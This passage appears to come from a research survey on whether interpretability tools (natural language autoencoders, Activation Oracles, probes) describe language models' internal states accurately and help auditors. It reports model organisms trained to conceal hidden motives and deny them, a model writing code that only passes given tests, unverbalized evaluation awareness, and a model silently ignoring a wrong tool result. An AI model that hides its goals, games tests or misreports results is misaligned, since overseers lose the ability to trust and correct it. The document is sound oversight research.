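Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the standard method's, but most of their claims were still unsupported. These percentages are not directly comparable with Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, which come from a different model and judge. A claim can be unsupported without being false, for example if it describes something the text leaves open.

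### An autoencoder that started with false descriptions

A 2026 experiment, which Lek and colleagues cite, tested what happens when the Claude-written summaries that start an autoencoder's training are bad. The researchers used Anthropic's released code and Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 documents instead of the usual 100,000. They otherwise changed only the summaries.

First they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. They chose it because Qwen is very unlikely to hold that view. After the supervised stage, the verbalizer ended every description with the sentence. Reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of that stage.

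Next they had Claude write a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. One summary compared a list of shops to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". Training removed most of this as well. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 descriptions in 1,000 still mentioned it, one of them about Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for it.

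In the third version, the researchers asked Claude for statements that were related to the text but entirely false. For a text about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude did not fully comply, since it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly.

Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the trained verbalizers' claims about 1,000 new texts, with partial credit for claims that were partly true:

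| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score after the supervised stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Reconstruction score at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the supervised stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start eventually reconstructed almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were still "implausible". The researchers use that word instead of "false" because a claim that is wrong about the text could conceivably be right about the model's computation. The normal autoencoder's claims also became less accurate as it trained.

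The researchers suggest two ways in which false descriptions could produce a good score. First, a few true words may account for most of the score. An autoencoder that started from only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, reached 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor can learn what each kind of falsehood indicates.

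Both explanations fit the Carthage results. Training removes a sentence that is the same for every activation, because it uses up space without helping to tell activations apart, but may keep a false statement that changes with the text, because that can help. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies its activation, and a description can do that even when almost every claim in it is false.

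The experiment used one small, fairly old model and little data. A larger model might recover better from a false start. Even the experiment's normal autoencoder was much less accurate than Anthropic's for Opus 4.6, yet the Opus autoencoder had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61. This is further evidence that reconstruction scores don't show which of two autoencoders is more truthful.

### Claims about what a model is thinking

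All these error rates concern claims about the input, which a user can check by reading the input. People use verbalizers mainly for claims they cannot check, such as that a model suspects it is being tested or knows that its answer is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their error rates do not cover such claims.

A verbalizer that gets three quarters of details wrong won't necessarily get three quarters of a model's thoughts wrong, because some of the details may be missing from the activation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B. The probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general meaning. A verbalizer that guesses missing details could still be right about a suspicion that the model represents strongly.

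However, nothing in training corrects false claims about what the model is thinking. Even when Bazzani and Mossing reward accuracy, their judge neither rewards nor penalises claims about the model's inner state, so measured accuracy could improve without any change in the claims an auditor cares about. Denamganaï also tested only claims that can be checked against the conversation, and acknowledges that verbalizers could be more or less accurate on other claims.

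Researchers can test the inference indirectly by creating situations in which a model probably has a certain thought. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the suspicion of being tested. They described 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of test prompts. In 7 of those 10 sets, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

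As expected, the rate also rose when they steered the model towards believing it was in a test and fell when they steered it away from that belief. When they rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several differences were small enough to be noise. A verbalizer could produce some of these results by recognising test-like text. The steering results are harder to explain that way, but the verbalizer may have detected the added vector rather than a belief.

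These results can be used to compare conditions, but not to estimate how strongly a model believes something. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer responses than reading the model's own words did, because the 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage.

Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks that it could not complete, and kept the cases in which it reliably invented a record without disclosing that the record was invented. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Descriptions of honest transcripts raised false alarms only about 1% of the time, but the detection rate varied widely between training runs.

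In the other test, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose that wrong option, a judge had to decide from the description whether the mark had influenced it or it would have made the same mistake anyway. Performance did not improve after the first 100 training steps, or with any of the changes that helped on other tests. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the mark.

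The accuracy of claims that can be checked is therefore at best a rough guide to the accuracy of those that can't. Some independent evidence supports broad claims, such as that the model suspects it is being tested. Nobody has comparable evidence for detailed accounts of why it suspects this, and the answers' poor record on details of the text is a reason for caution.

### Repetition, deletion and agreement with other tools

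Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. They described the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. This check needs no extra descriptions if the user is already reading several. But the descriptions all come from one verbalizer, so they can share a mistake. Early in its training, the first Carthage autoencoder gave the same sentence at every token.

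Another option is to delete a claim and measure the reconstruction error, which should rise if the claim was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this pattern on average, but it was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

Dingeto replaced claims instead of deleting them. Among 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen autoencoder, the replacement noticeably damaged the reconstruction for only about 2%. That is a lower bound, because the method also missed much of what the activation was known to contain. Denamganaï's measurements help explain the low figure, since they show that the reconstructor was more sensitive to a change of wording than to a change from true to false. The rebuilt activation typically pointed about 22 degrees away from the real one. Making one claim false increased that error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every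 claim true increased it by 1.78.

A claim can also matter to the reconstruction and still be false. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose exact contents were known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes that relied on false wording. With a separately trained reconstructor, most of the dependence on false wording disappeared, while the dependence on true claims remained. Deletion is therefore a more reliable test when the reconstructor was not trained with the verbalizer.

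Dingeto's preferred remedy is to train the target model so that a simple probe can read chosen facts from it, and then check the verbalizer's claims against the probe. In a small language model, Pythia-160M, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. When an adversary made the descriptions false while keeping the reconstruction score high, the AUROC was 0.95 with the extra training and 0.51 without it. This is a much stronger check than deletion, but it requires access to the target's training and, like a concept layer, covers only facts that someone chose beforehand.

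Users can also compare a description with the sparse autoencoder features that are active on the same token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement. However, the features tend to represent broad concepts, so they can support a claim that a text is about Korean history without supporting the name of a king. They can also mislead: *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) found that the GPT-2 features that responded most selectively to one name tended to have less effect on the output. Agreement between a description and the features is therefore better evidence that a concept is present than that the model uses it.

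### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compares five ways of getting a confidence score from four oracles, with 6,000 trials for each method and oracle. The task was again Taboo, with 20 secret words.

In the table, AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. Each range covers the four oracles, and the repeated-sampling row uses the standard amount of randomness.

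| How the score is obtained | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 56–78 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked for its confidence | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 7–43 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 4–26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 6–18 |
| Probability of each word on a list of the 20 candidates | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 8–13 |

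The confidence score an oracle writes does not help a user tell whether its answer is right. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B wrote higher scores, on average, when it was wrong. The probabilities the same oracles gave to fixed confidence labels did contain some information about whether the answers were right, but the written scores did not reflect it.

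Scoring a list of candidates also makes the answers more accurate. In free text, generic words such as "secret" and "password" compete with the right answer, and a list excludes them. With this method, the more confident half of each oracle's answers was right at least nine times out of ten. But the method always returns a word from the list, even if the real secret isn't on it.

An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list. For free text, the study recommends repeated sampling, and five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the amount of randomness. The work on improved oracles also used agreement between samples to filter answers. One oracle's answers to the secret word task were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers on which at least 80% of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the answers remained. In 1,000 cases, the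 filter would leave about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, while answering every case once would give 466 correct and 534 wrong.

Agreement measures consistency, so it cannot expose an error that an oracle makes every time. An oracle that answers "12" to every arithmetic problem could have perfect agreement. The calibration results also come only from the secret word game, which has one-word answers, so they do not show how well agreement would work for longer answers about a model's reasons. For those, someone first has to decide when two differently worded explanations count as the same.

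## Does the answer describe something the network uses?

A doctor who asks why a system chose a diagnosis wants to know what affected the choice. An interface may instead report something that is true and present in the system's activations but had no effect on the diagnosis.

### Information with zero weight

Suppose a network scores film reviews, and its last activation contains only two numbers. The first, a₁, measures how favourable the review is. The second, a₂, is 1 if the review is in French and 0 if it is in English. The score is

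score = 2·a₁ + 0·a₂.

A favourable French review with the activation (1.5, 1) scores 3. A probe can read the language from a₂ without error, and a verbalizer that answers "The text is in French" is right. But changing a₂ to 0 leaves the score at 3, while changing a₁ to −1.5 lowers it to −3. The activation encodes the review's language, but the score doesn't depend on that language.

Whether a network uses information depends on the output and the layer in question. The same a₂ could have a large weight in a second output that chooses the language of a reply. An earlier layer might also have used the language to compute a₁, since "pain" means bread in a French review. Changing a₂ at the last layer would not reveal this, because the network would already have computed a₁.

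Real language models also represent the language of a text in a form that simple probes can read. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tests whether the models use this representation by changing the language direction.

### What earlier work on probes found

Researchers found this problem with probes years before anyone trained an Activation Oracle. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% for a probe on a network trained on pairs with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started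 with, since probes did far worse on networks that started with random vectors.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went further and deleted the information. They trained a probe for a property, erased the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe could beat guessing. Then they checked whether BERT, an early transformer, could still predict words:

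| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Where phrases start | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last column is a control, because any deletion can do some damage. Deleting parts of speech did much more damage than the control, but deleting phrase starts did no damage. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The information was slightly useful in that setting, though much less than the probe's 85% accuracy might suggest.

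*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the mismatch in both directions in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the model's answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the same positions, but the activations there did not influence the answer.

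Even a probe that reads a direction the model uses may rely mostly on parts of that direction that have little effect on the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to answer falsely. The study broke the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features and compared these with the features to which the model's "True" or "False" answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Deleting shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, so the flips did not make the model honest.

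Deletion can also miss information that a network uses, because another part of the network may supply the same information. Munigety found that deleting one of GPT-2's name features weakened the model's preference for that name, but GPT-2 still chose the right name on 98% of prompts with fifteen such features deleted at once.

### Editing the answer and watching the behaviour

Natural language autoencoders allow a more direct test of an answer, because their reconstructor turns text back into an activation. A researcher can edit a description, reconstruct an activation from each version, and add the difference to the target model's activation. If the description captures something the model uses, the model's behaviour should change to match the edit.

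Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which someone sees a carrot and has to grab it, and the model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was planning the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. If h is the original activation and Δ is the difference between the two rebuilt ones, the new activation is

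h + α · |h| · Δ/|Δ|,

where α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

At that strength and above, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The researchers say the steering succeeds only about half the time. Some failures were odd endings such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", which don't suggest a coherent new plan.

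They also tried replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5. For Haiku, they used an autoencoder trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning. In Opus, the plan may be in another layer or spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

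The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply make the model more likely to write that word, even if the model has no plan. Comparing the vector with a steering direction built without descriptions can show whether the description contributes anything that ordinary steering would not. *VERS* (2026), which edits descriptions of Qwen3-1.7B's activations, makes this comparison using a direction computed from differences between average activations.

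Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address the objection with an edit that doesn't name the expected output. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The descriptions mentioned the reward for even numbers, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and added the resulting vector at a single token at the end of the formula. They averaged the vector over five descriptions and repeated the procedure ten times.

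The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The comparison with a random vector matters because the model's tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and almost any disturbance might have broken it. Small changes to the prompt could change the result, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

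This is better evidence than the rhyme, partly because removing the formula had already shown that the reward affects the choice. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to being told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. The edited state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the edit would have the same effect in all three cases. A stricter control would edit in an irrelevant penalty, such as one for long answers. If that edit also produced odd numbers, the effect would not depend on the described penalty for even numbers.

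Editing a description can also change parts of the activation that the edited words don't describe. Suppose a researcher changes "French" to "English" in a description of the film review's activation. An ideal reconstructor would change only a₂, and the score would stay at 3. But if English reviews in the reconstructor's training data were usually more favourable, it might change the activation from (1.5, 1) to (2, 0). The score would then rise to 4, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses the review's language.

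Deleting or changing a claim and checking the reconstruction error doesn't require steering, but as Dingeto notes, it measures the reconstructor's sensitivity to the claim, not the target model's. Šekrst and Geld suggest combining this test with steering. If editing a claim doesn't change the rebuilt activation, they recommend treating the claim as unverified. If it does, they recommend steering with the difference and checking whether the model does what the claim predicts. This would be fairly easy to automate, though someone would still have to work out what each claim predicts.

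### Changing the network and watching the answer

The reverse test is to change the target model's state and check whether the verbalizer's answer changes too. It also works for an Activation Oracle, which has no reconstructor.

For example, an oracle detected a weak "pirate" vector at a strength of 0.15, when the target's text had hardly changed. The text had fully changed by a strength of 0.5. The vector was too weak for the oracle to have detected it by reading the text, but this also means the oracle reported something the network barely used.

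A stronger vector would affect the output, but it might put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. Suppose the film-review network has one more term:

score = 2·a₁ + 0·a₂ + ReLU(a₂ − 5).

For real reviews, a₂ is 0 or 1, so the last term is always zero. If a researcher sets a₂ to 8, the score rises by 3, and the language seems to affect the score, though it doesn't for any real review.

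Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such cases "pernicious", because the intervention can activate a hidden pathway and seem to confirm the hypothesis. They distinguish these from harmless cases, such as changing a number that has zero weight everywhere. They also show how easily an intervention can push activations outside their normal range. If a network's activations all lie within a distance of 1 from some centre, then (1, 0) and (0, 1), measured from that centre, are both normal. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the range, at a distance of 1.41. They measured three common kinds of intervention and found that all three shifted activations from their natural distribution, but they stress that this does not by itself make the results wrong.

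Researchers can check whether an intervention puts the network in an unnatural state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared activations in Gemma 3 before and after its interventions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed above 0.99, and the lengths changed by no more than about 10%. Both differences were within the normal variation between prompts. The same interventions one token later moved the activations about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption could not explain the result. The rhyme experiment used a much larger change. If the added vector is half as long as the activation and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity falls to 0.89. Normal variation differs between models and layers, so the lower similarity doesn't prove that the state was unnatural, but it is a reason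 to check.

### Three manipulations of evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this second kind of test in their study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They compared tests with ordinary use, steered the model, and made test prompts more realistic. In these experiments, the share of responses whose descriptions mentioned a test changed broadly as expected. The language model that judged the descriptions agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186.

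The 5% noise floor is uncertain because it comes from only 50 ordinary coding sessions. The true rate of flags in such sessions could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. Ten of the 16 evaluations had flag rates above 5%, 7 of them with no stated suspicion, but a rate just above 5% is weak evidence.

To steer the model, the researchers built vectors from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control. They added these vectors at every layer, using a strength that usually left the text coherent. The expected shift appeared on all six evaluations they sampled, including two standard knowledge tests where the model never mentioned being tested.

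The more realistic prompts were test questions rewritten as ordinary requests. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The effects of these prompts were often within the noise.

Each manipulation has a different weakness, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any one result that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld argue that the difference could be how artificial the prompt looks or its benchmark formatting, rather than a belief about being tested. Rewriting the chemistry question changes all three, so it doesn't show which one the descriptions track.

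The rates change in the right direction but are not calibrated, partly because they depend on how many tokens the researchers describe. If each description independently had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test, describing 50 tokens per response would flag about 5% of responses, and describing 200 would flag about 18%. Comparisons between conditions therefore require describing the same number of tokens per response in each.

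None of the three manipulations tests whether the suspicion changes what the model does, and evidence from other studies is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements of this awareness in models' written reasoning and found at most small effects on the answers.

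### A model that marks its own suspicion

The main obstacle in the evaluation-awareness study is that no one knows which prompts the model suspected were tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* avoids this problem by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the share of replies with the symbol from 99.7% to 0.1% on MMLU, a standard knowledge test. Telling it that it was being evaluated raised the share from 5.0% to 94.3% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

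The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the model began reasoning. They used probes, an Activation Oracle, and the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into likely words by approximating the later layers. All three came from the original model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. Across four datasets, the best version of the probes had a median AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.632 for the oracle and 0.717 for the lens, where 0.5 is chance. With the oracle's adapter switched off, the best result was 0.580, so the oracle's training added little.

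One of the probe directions predicted the symbol no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.485, but steering along it raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. Steering the other way lowered the rate to 0.2%. The steering covered six layers and the probe read only one, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a direction that reliably changes a behaviour may predict poorly when the behaviour will occur, so successful steering does not prove that a tool can read the same state.

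These results come from one model and do not cover natural language autoencoders. The symbol also mostly tracks whether a prompt is formatted like an exam question. It appeared more often on prompts that the original model had described as test questions, but slightly less often on prompts whose purpose had made the original model suspicious. An auditor is probably more interested in that suspicion, and results based on the symbol are little evidence of whether any of these methods can detect it.

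## Do people and auditing agents reach correct conclusions?

Whether an answer helps an investigation depends on more than its accuracy. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English, the descriptions of its activations contained some invented details but still led researchers to faulty training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cheat on impossible coding problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder correctly showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the AI agents investigating the model then asked it general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

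Researchers measure a tool's usefulness by giving investigators a problem with a known answer and comparing their success with and without the tool. The investigators are usually AI agents, because people can't reuse a problem once they know its answer.

### A model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders in an auditing game that Marks and colleagues designed in 2025. The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to seek high scores from reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. The first stage of its training included invented documents about an Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained the target to act on 47 of the biases and hide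 that it was doing so.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the game. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the target, search the training data, and read sparse autoencoder features or the natural language autoencoder's descriptions. The auditor won only if its report showed that the target had learned that its odd habits, such as the chocolate, were documented biases of reward models.

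Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time when they had the descriptions and less than 3% of the time when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

The descriptions also raised the win rate when the agent could search all the training data. They didn't help when it could search only the first stage's data, because it found the invented documents almost at once by searching for "reward model". Agents with all the data assumed the problem came from later training and mostly looked there, so they did worse than agents with only the first stage's data. Sparse autoencoder features didn't reliably help in any condition. They revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea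 that connects them.

Winning without the training data is an advance, because in an earlier version of the game, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held whatever the target had learned from the invented documents. It could have supplied some of that knowledge itself, as the Qwen oracle did with censored facts. This wouldn't matter to an auditor looking for leads, since anyone with the target's weights can make such a copy, but it weakens the claim that the motive in the descriptions came from the target's activations. Giving activations from the original Haiku to the same verbalizer would help settle where it came from.

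The choice of layer is a bigger practical problem. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. At their usual layer, two thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor without the earlier work might well have picked the wrong layer.

The descriptions also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. They helped agents connect a habit to its cause, but only in a minority of runs. Repeating the audit would help. If runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of producing a correct report, 20 runs would produce at least one 94% of the time, compared with 46% if each had a 3% chance. Someone would still have to work out which reports were correct.

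### Two cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, although nobody had deliberately trained it to do so. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers searched the training data for translated prompts with untranslated replies. Retraining without the examples they found would be the strongest test of whether those examples caused the behaviour.

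In the other case, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. It might have trusted its own calculation or set out to deceive the user.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch rather than planned to mislead. The researchers checked the finding about 491 with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the final answer drew more on this early result than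 on the tool's output. This is good evidence that 491 came mainly from the model's own calculation. The conclusion about deception has less support because it depends on where the descriptions mentioned deception.

It is unclear how much the descriptions contributed to either diagnosis. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five hypotheses. The published cause was the first guess in all 20 attempts for the tool result, and among the first three guesses in 16 of 20 for the foreign-language replies. This test may have been easier than the original audit, because the people who described the behaviours knew the causes and could have unintentionally included telling details. Still, an auditor could probably have found both hypotheses by asking a chatbot.

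Anthropic has kept using the method. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the method revealed cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that wasn't mentioned in the prompt or the output. Such claims are harder to check than a sum or a set of training examples.

### Which tools help an agent

AuditBench covers many more hidden behaviours than the single game. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it. They also trained every model not to confess its behaviour, either by having it imitate replies that don't admit the behaviour or by using a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

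An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
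| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods, with prompts from the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's activations. Tools that read or change activations did help with one group, the models trained on documents and on discreet replies, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One model in this group was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an Activation Oracle, but in 15 with each of two tools that use a helper model.

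These gains disappeared on the models trained with KTO, where tools that use activations lowered success by about four percentage points on average. On the hardest group, trained with example conversations and KTO, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, a small individual experiment, found a similar pattern for natural language autoencoders. In one setting, the detection score fell from 0.40 to 0.31 after training on discreet replies and to zero after KTO.

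Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the agent's conclusions. Agents often neglected the tools, and they never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, which helps explain why a helper model made such a difference. Other tools distracted them. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated these. Agents also misread accurate evidence. Petri's summaries correctly described one model as growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for sycophancy.

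Results also vary with the behaviour being investigated. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for biases planted in models used for clinical questions. All three tools that use activations helped it find a bias about race, but steering made it worse at finding a bias about age.

### Predicting what a model will do

An investigator who understands a model should be able to predict its decisions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, fine-tuned 720 small models to follow hidden rules, such as one for choosing which cars to buy. Each rule used one to four of ten fields. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest had no training in explaining. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and predicted the rest:

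| Information besides the ten decisions | Truthful models | No explanation training | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| RelP, a gradient method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when the model was truthful, but it was slightly worse than using no method when the model wasn't. Gradient methods, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision, helped in every case. Scores from most other tools depended mainly on which field they described, not on whether the model's decision rule used that field. An agent could therefore learn that a model represented a car's colour without learning whether the colour affected the decision.

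Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b. The original names had apparently caused the errors. The researchers collected over a thousand such edits for each of two models, including many that made little difference, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which would change the behaviour.

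Opus did no better with an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than it did by reading the conversation. Some of the tools' outputs helped it and others misled it. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But when an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output described the feature as the cause only 0.6% of the time.

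Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools succeed in auditing games because an agent can look for content that doesn't belong in the conversation. Narrow fine-tuning leaves this content in the activations, such as reward models in a discussion of omelettes. In randomNum, by contrast, the parameter names were already in the prompt, so nothing stood out. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites Karvonen and colleagues for the finding that tools such as Activation Oracles do not clearly help interpretability agents.

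Opus was allowed only to read activations, not to change them or try the edits, so this result is not evidence against agents that run experiments. The researchers' own agent found the causes by running experiments, for one or two dollars per behaviour.

### People who question an AI system

TalkToModel's users found facts about a model more quickly and accurately than people using a dashboard. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) studied a different task, deciding whether to follow a model's advice, with 306 people in five groups of about 61. Each person judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time.

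One group saw only the recommendation. The others could also explore explanations, such as which features mattered most and what change would reverse the prediction. They used a dashboard, a scripted chat, a scripted chat that referred to the user's own reasons, or a chat run by a language model.

| Interface | Final accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their answer when the AI was wrong |
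|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat using the user's reasons | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| Language model chat | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

The last two columns cover cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. Explanations led people to drop both wrong answers and right ones, and the differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant. People who used the language model kept a correct answer only 11% of the time, significantly less often than people who used the dashboard. They were also the worst at identifying the features the AI relied on, although they spent 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

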